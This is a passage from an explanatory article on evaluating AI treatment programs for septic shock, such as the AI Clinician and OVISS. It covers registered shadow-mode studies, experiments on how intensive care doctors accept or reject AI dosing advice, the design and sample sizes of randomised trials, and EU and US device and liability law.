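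A comparison with simple rules that start vasopressin earlier might have been more useful. The study tested three simple rules, and all did worse than the clinicians. But these rules started vasopressin only when lactate was above 4 mmol/L, when the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues consider these thresholds too late to be clinically relevant and propose a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, a lactate of 2 or six hours. The program itself started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, so a rule simple enough for a doctor to remember might provide most of any benefit.

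The Bottom Line raises two further problems. The learning method could, without penalty, choose treatments that clinicians hadn't given to patients in a particular state. The evaluation also gives little weight to cases where the program and the clinician disagreed, which are likely to be the difficult ones. Of the patients who received vasopressin when the program also recommended it, only 14 percent started it in the recommended hour. The appraisal still favours testing a learned policy in real patients, once it has been updated to newer methods and with a person checking each decision.

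Kalimouttou and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, they plan to use the model in real clinical settings and later expand it nationally. In their paper, they call for randomised trials before bedside use.

### Registered studies of the AI Clinician

As of December 2026, no randomised trial of a learned fluid or vasopressor policy for sepsis appears to have reported results. Imperial College London, where the AI Clinician's researchers continued their work, has registered two small observational studies of the system in live intensive care.

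TrialX's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes the plan for the first study, XP1. Researchers would run the program in two British hospital trusts in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty, and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. They would then begin showing the advice to doctors to see whether they found it acceptable. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15, which is enough to test whether the software works with a hospital's records but too few to show whether patients benefit.

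The second study, XP2, planned to include 64 participants between February and June 2023. Its registry record, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, has not been updated since the day the study was due to start. The registry now lists both studies as "unknown", the status it assigns when a study has passed its planned completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. They may have finished without reporting, changed form or never enrolled anyone. Eight years after the AI Clinician appeared, there is still no public evidence of how its advice affects patients.

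### How doctors respond to advice

Researchers have learned more about how doctors respond to AI advice, because they can test this with invented patients. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to each prescribe doses of two drugs for 16 patients. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the doctor also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose from an AI program, or the program's dose with a simple explanation of which measurements had influenced it.

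The dose the program recommended strongly influenced what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation didn't increase that influence. Doctors' experience and attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely they followed the advice. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't match how much the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a hospital can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations help.

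Whether doctors can recognise bad advice matters more than whether they follow advice in general. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes an experiment with 40 doctors in a realistic mock intensive care unit to find out what leads them to trust or question a program's suggestions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports results from simulations of this kind, in which doctors prescribed for a mannequin with sepsis before and after seeing a recommendation. When the advice was unsafe, 92 percent of the doctors rejected it, but they also rejected safe advice 29 percent of the time. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the accompanying explanations, so the explanations probably weren't how they recognised the danger.

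This is encouraging, but 8 percent is a substantial share when a program gives advice all day. In the hazard tests, the AI Clinician recommended a dangerous dose at about 2 percent of data points. If doctors accepted 8 percent of those doses, and each patient had 18 decisions, about three patients in 100 would receive at least one dangerous dose. The real figure could be higher, because doctors in a simulation know somebody is watching and have only one patient to look after. Doctors would also find it harder to notice less obvious mistakes, such as another half-litre of fluid for someone whose earlier fluids are missing from the record.

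If doctors reject the program's advice whenever it differs from what they would have done, patients will receive ordinary care and won't benefit from the program, no matter how good its policy is.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

Once a policy has passed the checks on a hospital's past records, the next step is to run it silently on current patients. This can reveal problems that don't show up in a finished research database. A lactate result may reach the program half an hour after the blood is drawn, a pump may stop sending its infusion rate, or a recommendation may arrive after the doctor has acted. Sabounchi and colleagues also recommend watching for gradual shifts in the data and in the program's internal summary of the patient, because a shift in the summary can make the policy unreliable even when each measurement looks normal.

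Running the system silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians, can't show whether the advice saves lives. The patients still receive ordinary care, so researchers would have to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed the advice, as they do with hospital records.

In the next stage, doctors see the advice and decide how to use it. The researchers should set rules for stopping the study before it begins, and an independent group should apply them. In a small study, the number of deaths alone is an unreliable sign of harm. Suppose 40 percent of patients with septic shock normally die, and the program raises this to 45 percent. Among 100 patients, an average of 45 would then die, but under ordinary care at least 45 would die about 18 percent of the time.

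The rules should therefore also cover events more closely tied to dosing. The researchers could stop as soon as the program shows a dose that its safety limits should have blocked. They could pause if a patient's blood pressure falls below 55 mm Hg after a doctor follows advice to reduce norepinephrine, or if an important measurement stops arriving. Each event needs a review, since blood pressure can fall for many reasons.

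A randomised trial then compares doctors who receive the advice with doctors who don't. It measures the combined effect of the advice and the doctors' response to it, which is what a hospital would be introducing. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on the size of the benefit it has to detect. The figures below assume an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5 percent significance level.

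| Deaths under usual care | Deaths with advice | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | About 700 |
| 40% | 35% | About 2,900 |
| 40% | 38% | About 18,700 |

A trial the size of VASST could reliably detect a difference in death rates only if it was around 10 percentage points or more. CLOVERS and CLASSIC each had about 1,550 patients, too few to reliably detect a five-point difference at this death rate. If a trial that small found no difference, the treatment could still have a worthwhile benefit.

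A trial needs more patients if doctors often ignore the advice. If following the advice would reduce deaths from 40 to 35 percent, but it changes treatment for only half the patients it could help, the expected reduction is 2.5 percentage points and the trial needs about 12,000 patients. Doctors who have seen the advice for one patient may also treat the next one differently, so researchers may have to randomise whole units instead of individual patients. With 50 patients per unit and modest differences in outcome between units, randomising by unit roughly doubles the number of patients needed.

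Large trials also need rules for checking results before the trial ends. If an independent board checks five times and stops whenever the difference passes the ordinary 5 percent threshold, a program with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to help or harm. The board therefore needs a stricter threshold at the early checks. It may reasonably stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare success.

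A vasopressin trial could compare usual care, the OVISS program, and a fixed rule to start the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or 0.25. If the program and the fixed rule did equally well, hospitals could get the benefit without the software. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, makes the related point that the OVISS study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

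### Device law and responsibility for harm

Before a hospital can use such a program in routine care, its developer will probably need approval for it as a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A fixed rule about norepinephrine doses easily meets this condition, but a neural network's Q-values don't, because a doctor who sees the measurements and the recommended dose still has no practical way to check why that dose scored highest. The Food and Drug Administration has also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, since clinicians may not have time to review the advice.

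The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm that could follow from the decisions it informs. Software whose advice could lead to death or irreversible harm belongs in class III, the strictest. Software that advises on vasopressor doses very likely falls in this class, so an outside body would have to assess it before the developer could sell it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, and requires risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. It also mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission has since proposed changes to both laws, including later dates for some of the AI Act's requirements.

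These rules govern whether a developer may sell the program, but they don't settle who is responsible for an injury. Suppose the woman's emergency fluid is missing from her intensive-care record, the doctor accepts the program's advice to repeat it, and her lungs fill with fluid. The doctor could have asked about earlier treatment, the hospital failed to connect its two systems, and the developer could have made the program withhold advice when the fluid history was incomplete. A court might hold any of them responsible, depending on the country and the facts. Doctors generally remain responsible for what they prescribe, and following a program's recommendation is unlikely to excuse a dose that a careful colleague would have refused to give.

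Developers in Europe will face clearer liability under the EU's new product liability directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. That would be very difficult without a record of the measurements the program received, the version that was running, the dose it recommended and the dose the doctor gave. Hospitals should therefore keep all four for every recommendation, including those the doctor rejected.
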